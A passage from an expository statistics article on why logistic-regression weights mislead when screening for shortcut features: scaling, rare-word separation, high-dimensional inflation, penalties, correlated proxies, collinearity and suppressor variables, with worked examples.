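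Standardising a yes-or-no feature makes its weight hard to interpret. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* quotes a textbook that calls the practice "nonsense". A feature that is 1 for half of the people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its standardised weight is the change in the model's output for a move halfway from one category to the other.

Gelman proposes dividing numeric features by two standard deviations and leaving yes-or-no features unscaled. For an evenly split yes-or-no feature, going from 0 to 1 is a change of two standard deviations, so the two kinds of weight become comparable. A numeric feature's weight then describes how the model's output changes when the feature goes from a fairly low value to a fairly high one.

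One of Gelman's examples is a logistic regression predicting whether New York apartments had rodents. On the original scale, the weight on the number of defects in the apartment was 0.49, slightly smaller in magnitude than the weights for Hispanic residents (0.51) and white residents (−0.56). After the rescaling, the weight on defects was 1.47 and the other two were unchanged. Someone screening the raw weights would have picked out ethnicity first, although the difference between a well-kept and a run-down apartment affected the prediction much more.

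Gelman presents this as a sensible default and accepts that it doesn't settle questions of causation. It also works less well for yes-or-no features when one answer is much more common than the other. When 10% of cases are in one category, two standard deviations come to only 0.6, compared with the full difference of 1 between no and yes, and the gap is much wider for rarer features. This is a serious limitation for text, where a feature is often the presence of a word and most words are rare.

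### A rare word and a common one

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 documents, half are positive and half are negative. One word appears in 20 positive documents and 2 negative ones, and another appears in 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative ones. For simplicity, we fit a separate logistic regression for each word, with the word's presence as the only feature.

The weight is then the logarithm of the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive label with and without the word. For the rare word it is

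ln[(20 ÷ 2) ÷ (4,980 ÷ 4,998)] = 2.31

The standard error, which estimates how much the weight would vary from one sample to another, is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

√(1/20 + 1/2 + 1/4,980 + 1/4,998) = 0.74

Almost all of that comes from the 1/2, which is there because only two negative documents contain the word. One more such document would cut the weight to 1.90, and one fewer would raise it to 3.00.

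| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Positive documents containing it | 20 | 2,000 |
| Negative documents containing it | 2 | 1,000 |
| Weight | 2.31 | 0.98 |
| Standard error | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| z-score (weight ÷ standard error) | 3.1 | 21.5 |
| Standard deviation of the feature | 0.047 | 0.458 |
| Standardised weight | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Raw size puts the rare word first by a wide margin. The z-score and the standardised weight both put it second, for different reasons. The z-score is lower because the data say less about the rare word. The standardised weight is lower because the word is absent from 99.8% of the documents and can't affect their predictions. Gelman's default would not change the raw ranking here, because both features are yes-or-no and so keep their original scale. (He does provide an option that rescales them as well.)

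The raw weight is sometimes the better guide. A document that contains the rare word gets ten times the odds of a positive label. If the word is a hospital's name and the model is moved to that hospital, a feature that affected 22 training documents could affect every document the model classifies. The standardised weight understates the danger of such a shortcut, so the raw weight is the right number for judging the damage.

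Small counts also produce misleading weights in medicine. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, discuss a study of 158 patients with a heart-rhythm disorder. It reported that vascular disease multiplied the odds of a blood clot by 7.83, equivalent to a weight of 2.06, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.19 to 52.53. Only five patients had vascular disease, and two of them had clots. If only one of the five had had a clot, the odds ratio would have been 2.9.

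Adding more features can make this worse. In another study that Gosho and colleagues describe, the odds ratio linking excess amniotic fluid to newborn deaths was 21 on its own. It rose to 60 in a model with 14 features, fitted to data with only 17 deaths. Gosho and colleagues consider an estimate of 60 implausible and attribute it to the sparse data, although researchers often interpret such a change as the removal of confounding. A large dataset doesn't prevent this problem if the outcome or the feature is rare.

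### Weights with no upper limit

Suppose the rare word appears in 20 positive documents and no negative ones. Raising its weight makes the labels of those 20 documents more probable without making any other label less probable. This holds however large the weight already is, so the best weight is infinite.

Statisticians call this separation. *Bring More Data!*, a paper on the problem in medical research, gives the same simplest case, a two-by-two table with a zero in one cell. Combinations of features can cause it as well. In 1984 Albert and Anderson worked out exactly when it happens:

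- In complete separation, some weighted sum of the features puts every positive example on one side of a line and every negative example on the other.
- In quasi-complete separation, the weighted sum does this except for some examples that lie exactly on the line. The word with no negative documents is a case of this.
- If the classes overlap, so that no weighted sum can do either, the best weights are finite and unique (provided no feature duplicates a combination of the others).

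Under complete separation, doubling the constant and the weights that separate the classes moves every example further onto its correct side, so every training label becomes more probable. Doubling them again raises those probabilities further.

A perfect shortcut, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures, would cause separation and get an infinite weight. But rare features often separate the data by chance. If an irrelevant word appears in five documents, the chance that all five have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Out of 1,000 such words, around 60 would get infinite weights and outrank every real shortcut that makes even one mistake.

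In practice, software returns finite weights because the algorithm has to stop at some point. Gradient descent, for example, repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if this continues on completely separated data, the weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes.

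The weight grows very slowly during training. With a single feature that equals +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, the weight after t steps of size 1 is roughly ln t, or about 7 after a thousand steps and 14 after a million. On the same data, a feature's weight can therefore be above or below a fixed cutoff depending on when training stops.

A ranking is safer than a fixed cutoff here because the weights' proportions converge, but the ranking has a different meaning from before. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. Changing a feature's units changes the distances, and therefore which examples are closest and where the boundary goes.

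Separation can occur in some samples of a dataset and not in others. The thyroid-cancer study *Nomogram for postoperative pathological stratification of ≥0.2 cm clinically significant lymph node* included a marker that only 40 patients had. When the researchers refitted their model to resamples of the patients, the marker's odds ratio sometimes exceeded a billion, which corresponds to a weight of about 21. They switched to an L2 penalty, which kept the estimates finite.

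### Many features and too few examples

Weights can also be too large when there are many features relative to the number of examples, even if no single feature is rare and the best weights are finite.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent features, or five examples per feature. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times as large as the true weights, although under textbook theory they should be right on average. Sur and Candès derive an exact factor of 1.499 for this case. The factor is 1.168 with ten examples per feature, and it approaches 1 only when there are many more examples than features.

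The cause is related to separation. With 800 features, the model can use accidental patterns in the training data to push the two classes further apart than they really are, and the larger margins lead it to fit larger weights. With enough features, the model can separate the classes completely. In large samples, this happens as soon as the number of features exceeds half the number of examples, even if the labels are assigned by coin flip. When the features do predict the label, fewer are needed.

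Multiplying every weight by 1.5 would not change their order or which features exceed twice the mean, but it would matter for a fixed cutoff. The more serious problem for a ranking is that the weights are also noisier than textbook theory predicts. In one of the simulations, half of the features had true weights of around 7 and the other half had true weights of zero. (The weights are so big because the features had a standard deviation of only about 0.016.) The textbook formula gives a standard deviation of 2.66 for the fitted weights of the irrelevant features, but the actual figure was 4.75.

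After the inflation, the average fitted weight of the relevant features is about 10.5. In a screen, roughly 11 of the 400 irrelevant features would have fitted weights at least as far from zero as that average, given a standard deviation of 4.75. Under the textbook theory, with no inflation and less noise, only about 3 would have weights as large as a typical relevant feature's.

Using standard errors doesn't fix the screen, because software calculates them from the same theory. A test of an irrelevant feature should give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases. In this simulation it did in 10.8% of cases, and p-values below 0.0001 were almost 14 times as common as they should have been. The z-scores in the two-word example are trustworthy because each model has one feature and 10,000 documents. A model with thousands of words fitted to the same documents would need a different calculation.

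The theory assumes independent features that follow a bell curve. Sur and Candès also tried features that mimic genetic data, taking only the values 0, 1 and 2, and the same factor of 1.499 fitted well.

The inflation depends on only two numbers, the ratio of features to examples and the overall strength of the signal, so it can be corrected. Sur and Candès estimate the signal strength by fitting the model to smaller and smaller subsets until the classes separate, which happens sooner when the signal is stronger. *SLOE* (2021) offers a faster method, and its simulation with 4,000 examples and 800 features shows the same overestimated and noisy weights.

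### How a penalty changes the weights

People usually prevent infinite and inflated weights by adding a penalty. Scikit-learn's logistic regression applies an L2 penalty by default, so many people use one without choosing to.

The two words from before show what it does. Add a penalty of (λ/2) × w² to the total error over the 10,000 documents, leave the constant unpenalised, and refit each model:

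| Penalty strength λ | Weight on the rare word | Weight on the common word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.31 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

With λ = 10, the common word ranks first. The penalty is the same for both words, but only 22 documents support the rare word's weight, while 3,000 support the common word's. The penalty mostly helps a screen because it shrinks weights that rest on very little data, though it would also shrink the weight on a rare but genuine shortcut.

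With a penalty, a feature's units affect the predictions as well as the weights. Dividing a feature by c still means that its weight has to be c times as large to have the same effect, but this now multiplies its L2 penalty by c² (or its L1 penalty by c). In Gelman's earnings example, the squared weight would be about 0.0006 with height in inches and 2.4 million with height in miles. Any ordinary penalty would shrink the weight for miles to almost nothing, so the predictions would barely depend on height.

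The rare word gives a less extreme example. Suppose an analyst standardises the columns before fitting, as many guides recommend, and keeps λ at 10. Standardising divides the rare word's column by 0.047, so the penalty on the original weight becomes about 450 times weaker. In the original units, the weight is 2.28 instead of 0.59. This change of units alone raises the predicted probability that a document containing the word is positive from 64% to 91%.

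In scikit-learn's wage model, which used a penalty too small to matter in practice, standardising the numeric columns barely changed the results. Scikit-learn recommends standardising when the penalty is large enough to matter, so that it applies equally to the numeric features. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, build the scaling into the method. They rescale every feature that isn't yes-or-no to a standard deviation of 0.5, then apply a weak prior. The prior is an assumption about which weights are plausible, and it acts as a penalty on the rest. Their default is the Cauchy distribution, which favours small weights but allows an occasional large one.

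Other penalties are designed for sparse data. Firth's method (1993) adds a term that removes the largest part of the small-sample bias and always gives finite weights. A related approach adds a few imaginary records to the data to represent, for example, a prior belief that an odds ratio probably lies between 1/39 and 39. Gosho and colleagues compared several such methods on simulated datasets with rare outcomes. Firth's method still left considerable bias. The imaginary records worked better for features with a real effect, and a different prior worked better for features with none, but analysts usually don't know in advance which features have an effect.

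### Penalty strength and spurious features

A moderate penalty can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, even though penalties generally shrink weights. A very strong penalty reduces that reliance.

Take a core feature and a spurious feature, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other. The label is a number equal to the core feature plus random noise. Given plenty of data, a linear regression without a penalty gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength τ, the weight on the spurious feature is

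ρτ ÷ [(1 + τ)² − ρ²]

If the correlation is 0.8, this gives:

| Penalty strength τ | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.07 |

As the L2 penalty gets stronger, the weight on the core feature's correlated companion rises from zero, peaks when τ is 0.6 and then falls. The penalty is larger for one large weight than for two smaller ones with the same total, so the model moves some of the weight from the core feature to the companion. Eventually the penalty is strong enough to shrink both weights.

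Bombari and Mondelli's *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves results about how a penalty affects a linear model's reliance on spurious features, for inputs with hundreds of features split into a core half and a spurious half. They measure reliance by replacing the core half with an unrelated one and checking whether the output is still correlated with the original label. Without a penalty, the expected reliance is zero as long as there are enough examples to determine the weights. It rises as the penalty gets stronger, then falls back towards zero when the penalty is very strong.

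The penalty that gives the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in the range where reliance on the spurious half still rises as the penalty increases. So an analyst who tunes the penalty for accuracy, as most do, will end up with some reliance that an unpenalised model would not have on average. This reliance improves test accuracy if, for example, boats in the test photographs also tend to have blue backgrounds, but it reduces accuracy when boats and blue backgrounds no longer go together.

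Bombari and Mondelli found the same pattern in coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, where colour was the spurious feature. Reliance on colour rose until λ reached about 10. In simulated Gaussian data, reliance on the spurious feature peaked when λ was about 1.

They also found that a penalised model relies more on spurious features whose variation lies mostly in a few directions, as when the pixels of a background change together. With λ fixed at 1, they processed the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to spread this variation more evenly. The more evenly they spread it, the less the model relied on the background. This resembles the effect of units, because the model can use a strong, coordinated pattern with small weights, which incur little penalty.

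The results are for linear regression with squared error and may not hold exactly for logistic regression. The proof about the best penalty also requires that there are many more examples than features and that the core features are uncorrelated with each other. A more important assumption is that the label depends only on the core half and that the model receives that half without error. Real datasets rarely record everything that matters. If part of the core information is missing, a spurious feature correlated with the missing part can get a weight even without a penalty.

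## How do correlated proxies hide a shortcut?

Datasets often record the same information in several features. In a collection of chest X-rays, the scanner model, the image resolution, the file format and the lettering in the corner of the picture might all indicate the hospital. Each of these features is correlated with the hospital, so a model can use it as a proxy. If the hospital is a shortcut, the model can rely heavily on it while giving each proxy only a small weight, and a screen that checks weights one at a time will miss it.

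### Ten proxies and one core feature

The formula w = Σ⁻¹δ gives each proxy's weight. For simplicity, suppose every feature has variance 1 within each class. The matrix Σ then contains only correlations, and raw and standardised weights are the same.

Take two features that each have a gap of 1 between the class averages, and a correlation of ρ with each other. Multiplying both sides of the formula by Σ gives Σw = δ, which is a pair of equations:

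w₁ + ρw₂ = 1

ρw₁ + w₂ = 1

The two weights must be equal, so each is 1/(1 + ρ). That is 1 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.56 if their correlation is 0.8, and it approaches 0.5 as they become identical. With k features of this kind, each equation has k − 1 terms in ρ instead of one, so each weight is

w = 1/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose a model has ten proxies for one shortcut, each with a gap of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the others. Each proxy gets a weight of 1/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or 0.12. The model also has one core feature with a gap of 0.5, uncorrelated with the proxies, which gets a weight of 0.5.

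The 11 absolute weights sum to 1.72, so their mean is 0.156 and the cutoff, twice the mean, is 0.31. The screen flags the core feature and none of the proxies.

Yet the ten proxies together separate the classes about five times as much as the core feature does. A feature's weight times its gap is the amount by which it separates the average log-odds of the two classes, and the sum of these products is the discriminating power of a set of features. That sum is 10 × 0.122 × 1 = 1.22 for the proxies and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the core feature. The full model classifies 72.8% of examples correctly. If an auditor deletes the flagged core feature and refits the model, accuracy falls only to 71.0%, and the new model relies entirely on the shortcut. Deleting the ten proxies instead would lower accuracy to 59.9%.

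The number of proxies determines what the screen finds. The core feature's weight is 0.5 in every row of this table:

| Number of proxies | Weight on each | Discriminating power of all the proxies | Twice-the-mean cutoff | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.07 | Nothing |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 0.83 | Nothing |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.49 | Core feature |
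| 10 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 0.31 | Core feature |

A simple ranking works better than the cutoff when there are one or two proxies, because the shortcut ranks first. With three or more, the core feature ranks above every proxy, even though the model relies on the shortcut slightly more than it does with fewer proxies.

Each of these weights is correct, because changing one proxy by one unit while holding the other nine fixed changes the log-odds by only 0.12. But when a patient goes to a different hospital, the scanner, resolution and file format all change together. Moving all ten proxies by one unit changes the log-odds by 1.22, compared with 0.5 for the core feature.

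Deleting features one at a time doesn't expose the shortcut either. With one proxy gone, the weight on each of the other nine rises slightly, to 0.135, and their discriminating power falls only from 1.220 to 9/7.4, or 1.216. An auditor could delete each of the ten in turn and conclude every time that the feature hardly matters. Even a single remaining proxy keeps 82% of the original power.

### Zero and reversed weights

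Proxies that differ in quality can get more surprising weights. Call two features A and B, with gaps δ_A and δ_B and a correlation of ρ. Solving the pair of equations gives

w_A = (δ_A − ρδ_B)/(1 − ρ²)

and the same for B with the letters swapped. The top of the fraction is the part of A's gap that B doesn't already account for, and the bottom is the part of A's variance that B can't predict. So the weight depends on what A adds to B, and A's own association with the label may be much larger or smaller than that.

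With a correlation of 0.8 and a gap of 1 for A, three different gaps for B give three very different results:

| Gap for A | Gap for B | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | −0.83 |

When B's gap is 0.8, its weight is exactly zero, although B on its own would be a good predictor with a weight of 0.8. B's gap equals its correlation with A times A's gap (0.8 × 1), so B adds no information once the model includes A.

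B's zero weight means the model doesn't rely on B. If B is a shortcut and A is a core feature, this model avoids the shortcut, but another model could still use it. If A is also a shortcut, and an auditor flags it, deletes it and refits the model, B's weight rises from 0 to 0.8, and the new model keeps 64% of the old one's discriminating power. Similarly, when LMSYS left length out of its chatbot rankings, the weight on lists more than tripled.

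When B's gap is 0.5, its weight is negative even though B is higher on average in the positive class. A is 1 higher on average in that class, so given the correlation, we would expect B to be 0.8 higher. The actual difference is only 0.5, so among examples with the same value of A, B is on average 0.3 lower in positive examples than in negative ones. Dividing −0.3 by 0.36, the part of B's variance that A doesn't predict, gives a weight of −0.83.

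B's weight of −0.83 accurately describes how the model relies on B, since raising B alone by one unit lowers the log-odds by 0.83. Raising A and B together by one unit increases the log-odds by about the same amount (1.67 − 0.83). But B is positively associated with the label, so someone who read the weight's sign as the direction of that association would get it wrong. A screen that ignores signs would overstate B's individual effect, because B's absolute weight is 0.83 here but would be only 0.5 if B were the only feature. Correlation can therefore make a feature's weight either larger or smaller than it would be if the feature were used alone.

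### Age, experience and education

These examples assume that Σ and δ are known exactly. In a real sample they are estimates, and correlated features can make the weights vary widely from one sample to the next.

The 1985 wage model gave experience and age weights with opposite signs. To test those signs, scikit-learn refitted the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the workers. In some fits the weight on experience was positive and the weight on age negative, and in others the signs were reversed. Dropping age made the weight on experience much steadier.

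The reason is the near-exact rule that age equals education plus experience plus six. If the rule held for every worker, an analyst could subtract any number c from the weights on education and experience, add c to the weight on age, and adjust the constant by 6c, and every prediction would stay the same. These three sets of weights would then be equivalent:

| | Education | Experience | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
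| Weights in the original fit | 0.055 | 0.035 | −0.031 |
| Same predictions, with no weight on age | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Same predictions, with no weight on experience | 0.020 | 0 | 0.004 |

Presumably a few workers' records break the rule, and those few records decide how the weight is divided.

The two largest standardised weights, 0.43 for experience and −0.36 for age, mostly cancel. In the second row of the table, experience has a standardised weight of about 0.05 and education about 0.06, close to the weights for union membership and sex. A screen based on weight size would have ranked age and experience highest because the model was subtracting two nearly identical quantities.

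### Variance inflation factors

Statisticians have a standard measure of this problem. Use linear regression to predict one feature from all the others, and let R² be the share of its variance that the regression explains. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, is 1/(1 − R²). Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, derive it from the variance of a fitted weight. For standardised features,

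variance of the weight = (noise variance ÷ number of examples) × VIF

In logistic regression this is only approximate, because examples whose labels are hard to predict count for more.

With only two features, R² is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.8 gives a VIF of 2.8. A correlation of 0.99 gives a VIF of 50, which makes the standard error about seven times as large as it would be without the correlation. A VIF above 10 is a common rule of thumb for severe collinearity.

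Sharma and colleagues tried this on a dataset of 21,263 superconductors, where the aim is to predict the temperature below which a material loses all electrical resistance. The dataset has 81 features, most of them overlapping summaries of the same eight properties, such as the mean, geometric mean and weighted mean of the atomic radius. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had a VIF of around 10,000, so an analyst would need about 10,000 times as many examples to estimate its weight as precisely as an uncorrelated feature's. This feature also had one of the largest weights in the model.

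They then fitted the model to 500 resamples of 810 materials each. Many weights varied between resamples by at least their average size. With 16,200 materials per resample, the weights became stable, but their pattern still made little physical sense. For example, the mean and geometric mean of the atomic mass are strongly correlated and are associated with the temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs. The model wasn't overfitting, since its R² was 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on new data.

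More data reduces the random scatter in the weights, which is what a VIF measures, but it doesn't remove split, zero or reversed weights, because those are the correct solution to the equations.

For the same reason, a low VIF doesn't rule out a hidden shortcut. Each of the ten proxies has a VIF of 4.5 within a class and 5.6 across both classes, well below the usual threshold, so an auditor who checked for collinearity before running the screen would see no problem. But relative to its size, the total weight on the ten proxies can be estimated about 20 times as precisely as any one of the ten weights.

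Collinearity also limits methods that don't use linear weights. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of collinear features can at once match the model it describes, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. With two interchangeable features, retraining can flip the order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they propose averaging over many models and reporting ties.

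### Columns made from categories

Analysts often create collinear features when they split a category into yes-or-no columns, which is known as one-hot encoding. Every worker in the wage survey has exactly one occupation, so the occupation columns always add up to 1. Adding the same number to all the occupation weights and subtracting it from the constant doesn't change any predictions, so only the differences between those weights are meaningful.

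Scikit-learn kept all six occupation columns in the wage model and used a tiny L2 penalty, which picks weights that sum to roughly zero. Many analysts drop one column instead and use it as the baseline. If they dropped service work, the other weights would all shift by 0.091:

| Occupation | All six columns kept | Service dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Professional | 0.072 | 0.163 |
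| Clerical | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| Other | −0.025 | 0.066 |
| Sales | −0.047 | 0.044 |
| Service | −0.091 | No weight |

The predicted wages are the same in both columns, but the weights differ. Service work narrowly has the largest absolute weight in the left-hand column and isn't listed in the right-hand one. Clerical work goes from no weight to a substantial one.

Overlap between different categories is harder to spot. The Adult census data record marital status, household relationship and sex separately, so one-hot encoding produces columns for "married", "husband" and "male". Husbands make up 41% of the records. If wives make up another 5%, the correlation between "husband" and "married" is about 0.9. The model can put the influence of being a married man in any of these columns or spread it over all three, and deleting "husband" leaves most of the information.

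Editing one column has the same weakness as using its weight. Setting "husband" to yes for an unmarried woman, while leaving the other columns alone, shows how much the model relies on that column, but not how much it relies on whether the person is a married man.

### What penalties do to a group of proxies

When two features are exact copies of each other, the data can't determine how a linear model should divide weight between them, so the division depends on the penalty. Suppose the model needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L2 penalty is 1² = 1 if one feature gets all the weight and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the two share it equally, so L2 always splits the weight evenly. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases and for every division in between, so there is no single best answer. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for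 linear regression with any number of features.

When the features are very similar but not identical, L1 tends to keep one and set the others to zero, and small accidents of the sample determine which one it keeps. Statisticians had noticed this for years before Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved it for a simple case. They took two almost noiseless proxies for a hidden variable, plus a weaker feature. As the penalty loosened, one of the two proxies entered the model first, each with equal probability, and the next feature to enter was the weaker one. (The effect requires a high correlation. With unlimited data, L1 would give the ten proxies above equal weights, because at a correlation of 0.8 each one still carries some information of its own.)

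The wage data show both patterns. With a moderate L2 penalty, age and experience both got positive weights, which were smaller and steadier than before. According to scikit-learn, the penalty shares the weight "so neither alone would have strong weights". With an L1 penalty, the model dropped one of the two, and both weights still varied a lot between fits. This may also be why Rodriguez-Alvarez's L1 model relied on "Husband" alone. A different sample might have produced much the same model with "married" in place of "Husband".

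L1 helps a weight screen by concentrating the shortcut's weight on one feature, which makes it easier to detect. But the auditor may delete that feature and believe the problem is solved while its close copies remain in the data with weights of zero.

Stability selection, a common way to make L1 more reliable, fits the model to many random halves of the data and counts how often it selects each feature. With proxies, this makes the problem worse. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 examples with ten proxies for a strong hidden signal, ten weak but genuine features and 80 irrelevant ones. Any one of the proxies would have been the best single predictor. But the proxies "split the vote" because the model tended to select a different one on each half of the data, and many of the weak features outranked them.

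Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the two penalties, adding λ₁ times the sum of the absolute weights to λ₂ times the sum of their squares. The L1 part sets the weights of useless features to zero, while the L2 part gives correlated features similar weights. If two features have weights with the same sign and a correlation of ρ, the difference between their weights, relative to the overall size of the outcome, is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂. This limit shrinks towards zero as the features become identical.

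In one simulation, 15 features affected the target, in three groups of five near-copies, and another 25 were noise. L1 typically kept 11 features and the elastic net kept 16. Another simulation had two hidden variables, one with ten times the influence of the other, and three noisy copies of each. The elastic net gave the three copies of the more influential variable weights of similar absolute size, which made the group easy to see. The L1 weights were erratic and showed no grouping.

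The elastic net therefore keeps proxies on the list, but it doesn't stop them from having small individual weights. The same is true of L2. In linear regression on standardised features, an L2 penalty amounts to adding a number α to each diagonal entry of the correlation matrix before inverting it. Doing this to Σ in the ten-proxy example gives:

| α | Weight on each proxy | Weight on the core feature | Twice-the-mean cutoff | Flagged |
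|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.500 | 0.313 | Core feature |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.243 | Core feature |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.108 | Nothing |

A strong enough penalty puts the proxies ahead of the core feature because it makes the weights roughly proportional to the gaps. But the ranking then only lists individual associations, which an analyst could get without fitting a model.

There is also no obvious value of α to choose. Sharma and colleagues found that α = 0.1 removed most of the alternating signs in the superconductor weights without hurting the predictions. It also keeps every VIF below 2.5, since under an L2 penalty a VIF can't exceed 1/(4α). But they warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically with α even when accuracy hardly changes, so we can't assume that the penalty that predicts best also gives the right weights.

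### Screening groups of features

When proxies share their weight, an obvious remedy is to group them and then screen the groups. *Identification of long non-coding transcripts with feature selection*, a genomics study, did this because highly related features "could compete for the same rank". It clustered features so that every pair within a highly correlated cluster had an absolute correlation above 0.8, then replaced each of these clusters with one of its members. In the ten-proxy example, the correlations between proxies are 0.84 over both classes together, so this rule would put all ten proxies in one group and leave the core feature out of it.

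Keeping only one proxy from the group gives it a weight of 1, twice the core feature's. Averaging the ten works slightly better because their separate noise partly cancels and the average keeps the full discriminating power of 1.22. Faletto and Bien use a weighted average that gives more weight to the proxies L1 selects most often. They also score each cluster by how often L1 selects at least one of its members, so the members no longer split the vote.

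An auditor can also leave the model as it is and score the groups afterwards. For each example, the auditor multiplies the features in a group by their weights and adds up the products. The group's score is the standard deviation of this sum across examples, which for a single feature equals its absolute standardised weight. When the standard deviation is taken within a class, the group of ten proxies scores 1.10 and the core feature 0.5, so the shortcut ranks first. The advantage over replacing the proxies and refitting is that these scores describe the original model rather than a new one.

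Grouping can make the cutoff useless. In the ten-proxy example, it leaves two entries instead of 11, too few for a twice-the-mean rule to flag anything, so the auditor would have to rank the groups or use a different rule. Grouping also unfairly favors large groups, because 50 irrelevant features together fit more noise than one does.

The groups depend on arbitrary choices. With a threshold of 0.9, the ten proxies would have stayed separate, and the screen would have missed them again. Pairwise correlations may also not reveal features that are redundant only in combination. For example, the six occupation columns always add up to 1, but no two of them have to be strongly correlated. VIFs detect this kind of redundancy, so it makes sense to check them as well as pairwise correlations.

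To remove a shortcut after flagging it, the auditor has to delete the whole group of correlated features, including any with zero or negative weights. Many textbooks advise keeping one feature from such a group and dropping the rest, which is reasonable for prediction and helps expose a shortcut but doesn't remove it.

That is safe only if everything in the group is a proxy for the shortcut. Shortcuts are often correlated with core features, which is why they predict the label. In the bird photographs, measurements of webbed feet and of water in the background could easily end up in the same group. The group's score would then show how much the model relies on the two together, and deleting the group would remove the measurements of webbed feet as well as those of water.

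## Why can a feature unrelated to the label get a large weight?

Each of the ten hospital proxies predicted the label to some extent. A feature can also get a large weight without predicting the label if it helps the model remove noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

The simplest case has two features:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal determines the label, which is unrelated to the noise. On its own, x₁ predicts the label imperfectly and x₂ does no better than guessing. But x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, so the best linear classifier gives the two features weights of equal size and opposite sign.

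Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a practical example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose a classifier uses measurements from before and after a stimulus to detect whether a person's brain responded to it. The difference between the two measurements shows the response, so both can get large weights, even though the earlier one contains no information about the response.

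### Breakfast before a blood test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test, against their doctor's instructions. Their blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 (presumably in grams) with a standard deviation of 25, and it is unrelated to diabetes. Of these patients, 15% have the disease.

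We can work out the logistic regression exactly. Among people who ate the same breakfast, glucose follows a bell curve with a variance of 100, and diabetes moves its centre up by 40. The weight on glucose is therefore 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. The model also has to subtract the 0.4C that came from breakfast, which gives

log-odds = 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7

A glucose reading of 125 means an 81% chance of diabetes after 30 grams of carbohydrate but only a 3% chance after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. The weight of −0.16 on carbohydrate is correct and useful, but someone who took it as a fact about health would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

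Martin and Haufe explain the weight causally. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose, so glucose is a "collider", a variable with two separate causes. Diabetes and breakfast are unrelated in the whole group, but they become related among people with the same glucose reading, because a high reading after a small breakfast probably means diabetes. The weight on breakfast describes how the prediction changes with breakfast when glucose stays fixed, so it reflects this relation.

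### A suppressor with twice the weight

Haufe and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists, who often train classifiers on brain recordings and treat large weights as a sign of where a mental process takes place. One of their examples has two channels and two classes. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Within each class, channel 1 has a variance of 1.02, channel 2 has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30.

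The gaps are therefore 3 and 0, and the formula w = Σ⁻¹δ gives

w₁ = 3 × 0.15 ÷ 0.063 = 7.14

w₂ = 3 × 0.30 ÷ 0.063 = 14.29

where 0.063 is the determinant of the covariance matrix, 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30². Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, although its distribution is the same in both classes. It earns that weight by raising accuracy from 93.1%, using channel 1 alone, to 99.0%.

Part of the two-to-one ratio comes from units. Channel 2 has a standard deviation of only 0.39 within a class, compared with 1.01 for channel 1, so it needs a large weight to cancel much noise. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation reverses the order, giving 7.2 for channel 1 and 5.5 for channel 2.

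Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule for two features. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within a class and ρ is the correlation, then

w₂ ÷ w₁ = −ρ × s₁ ÷ s₂

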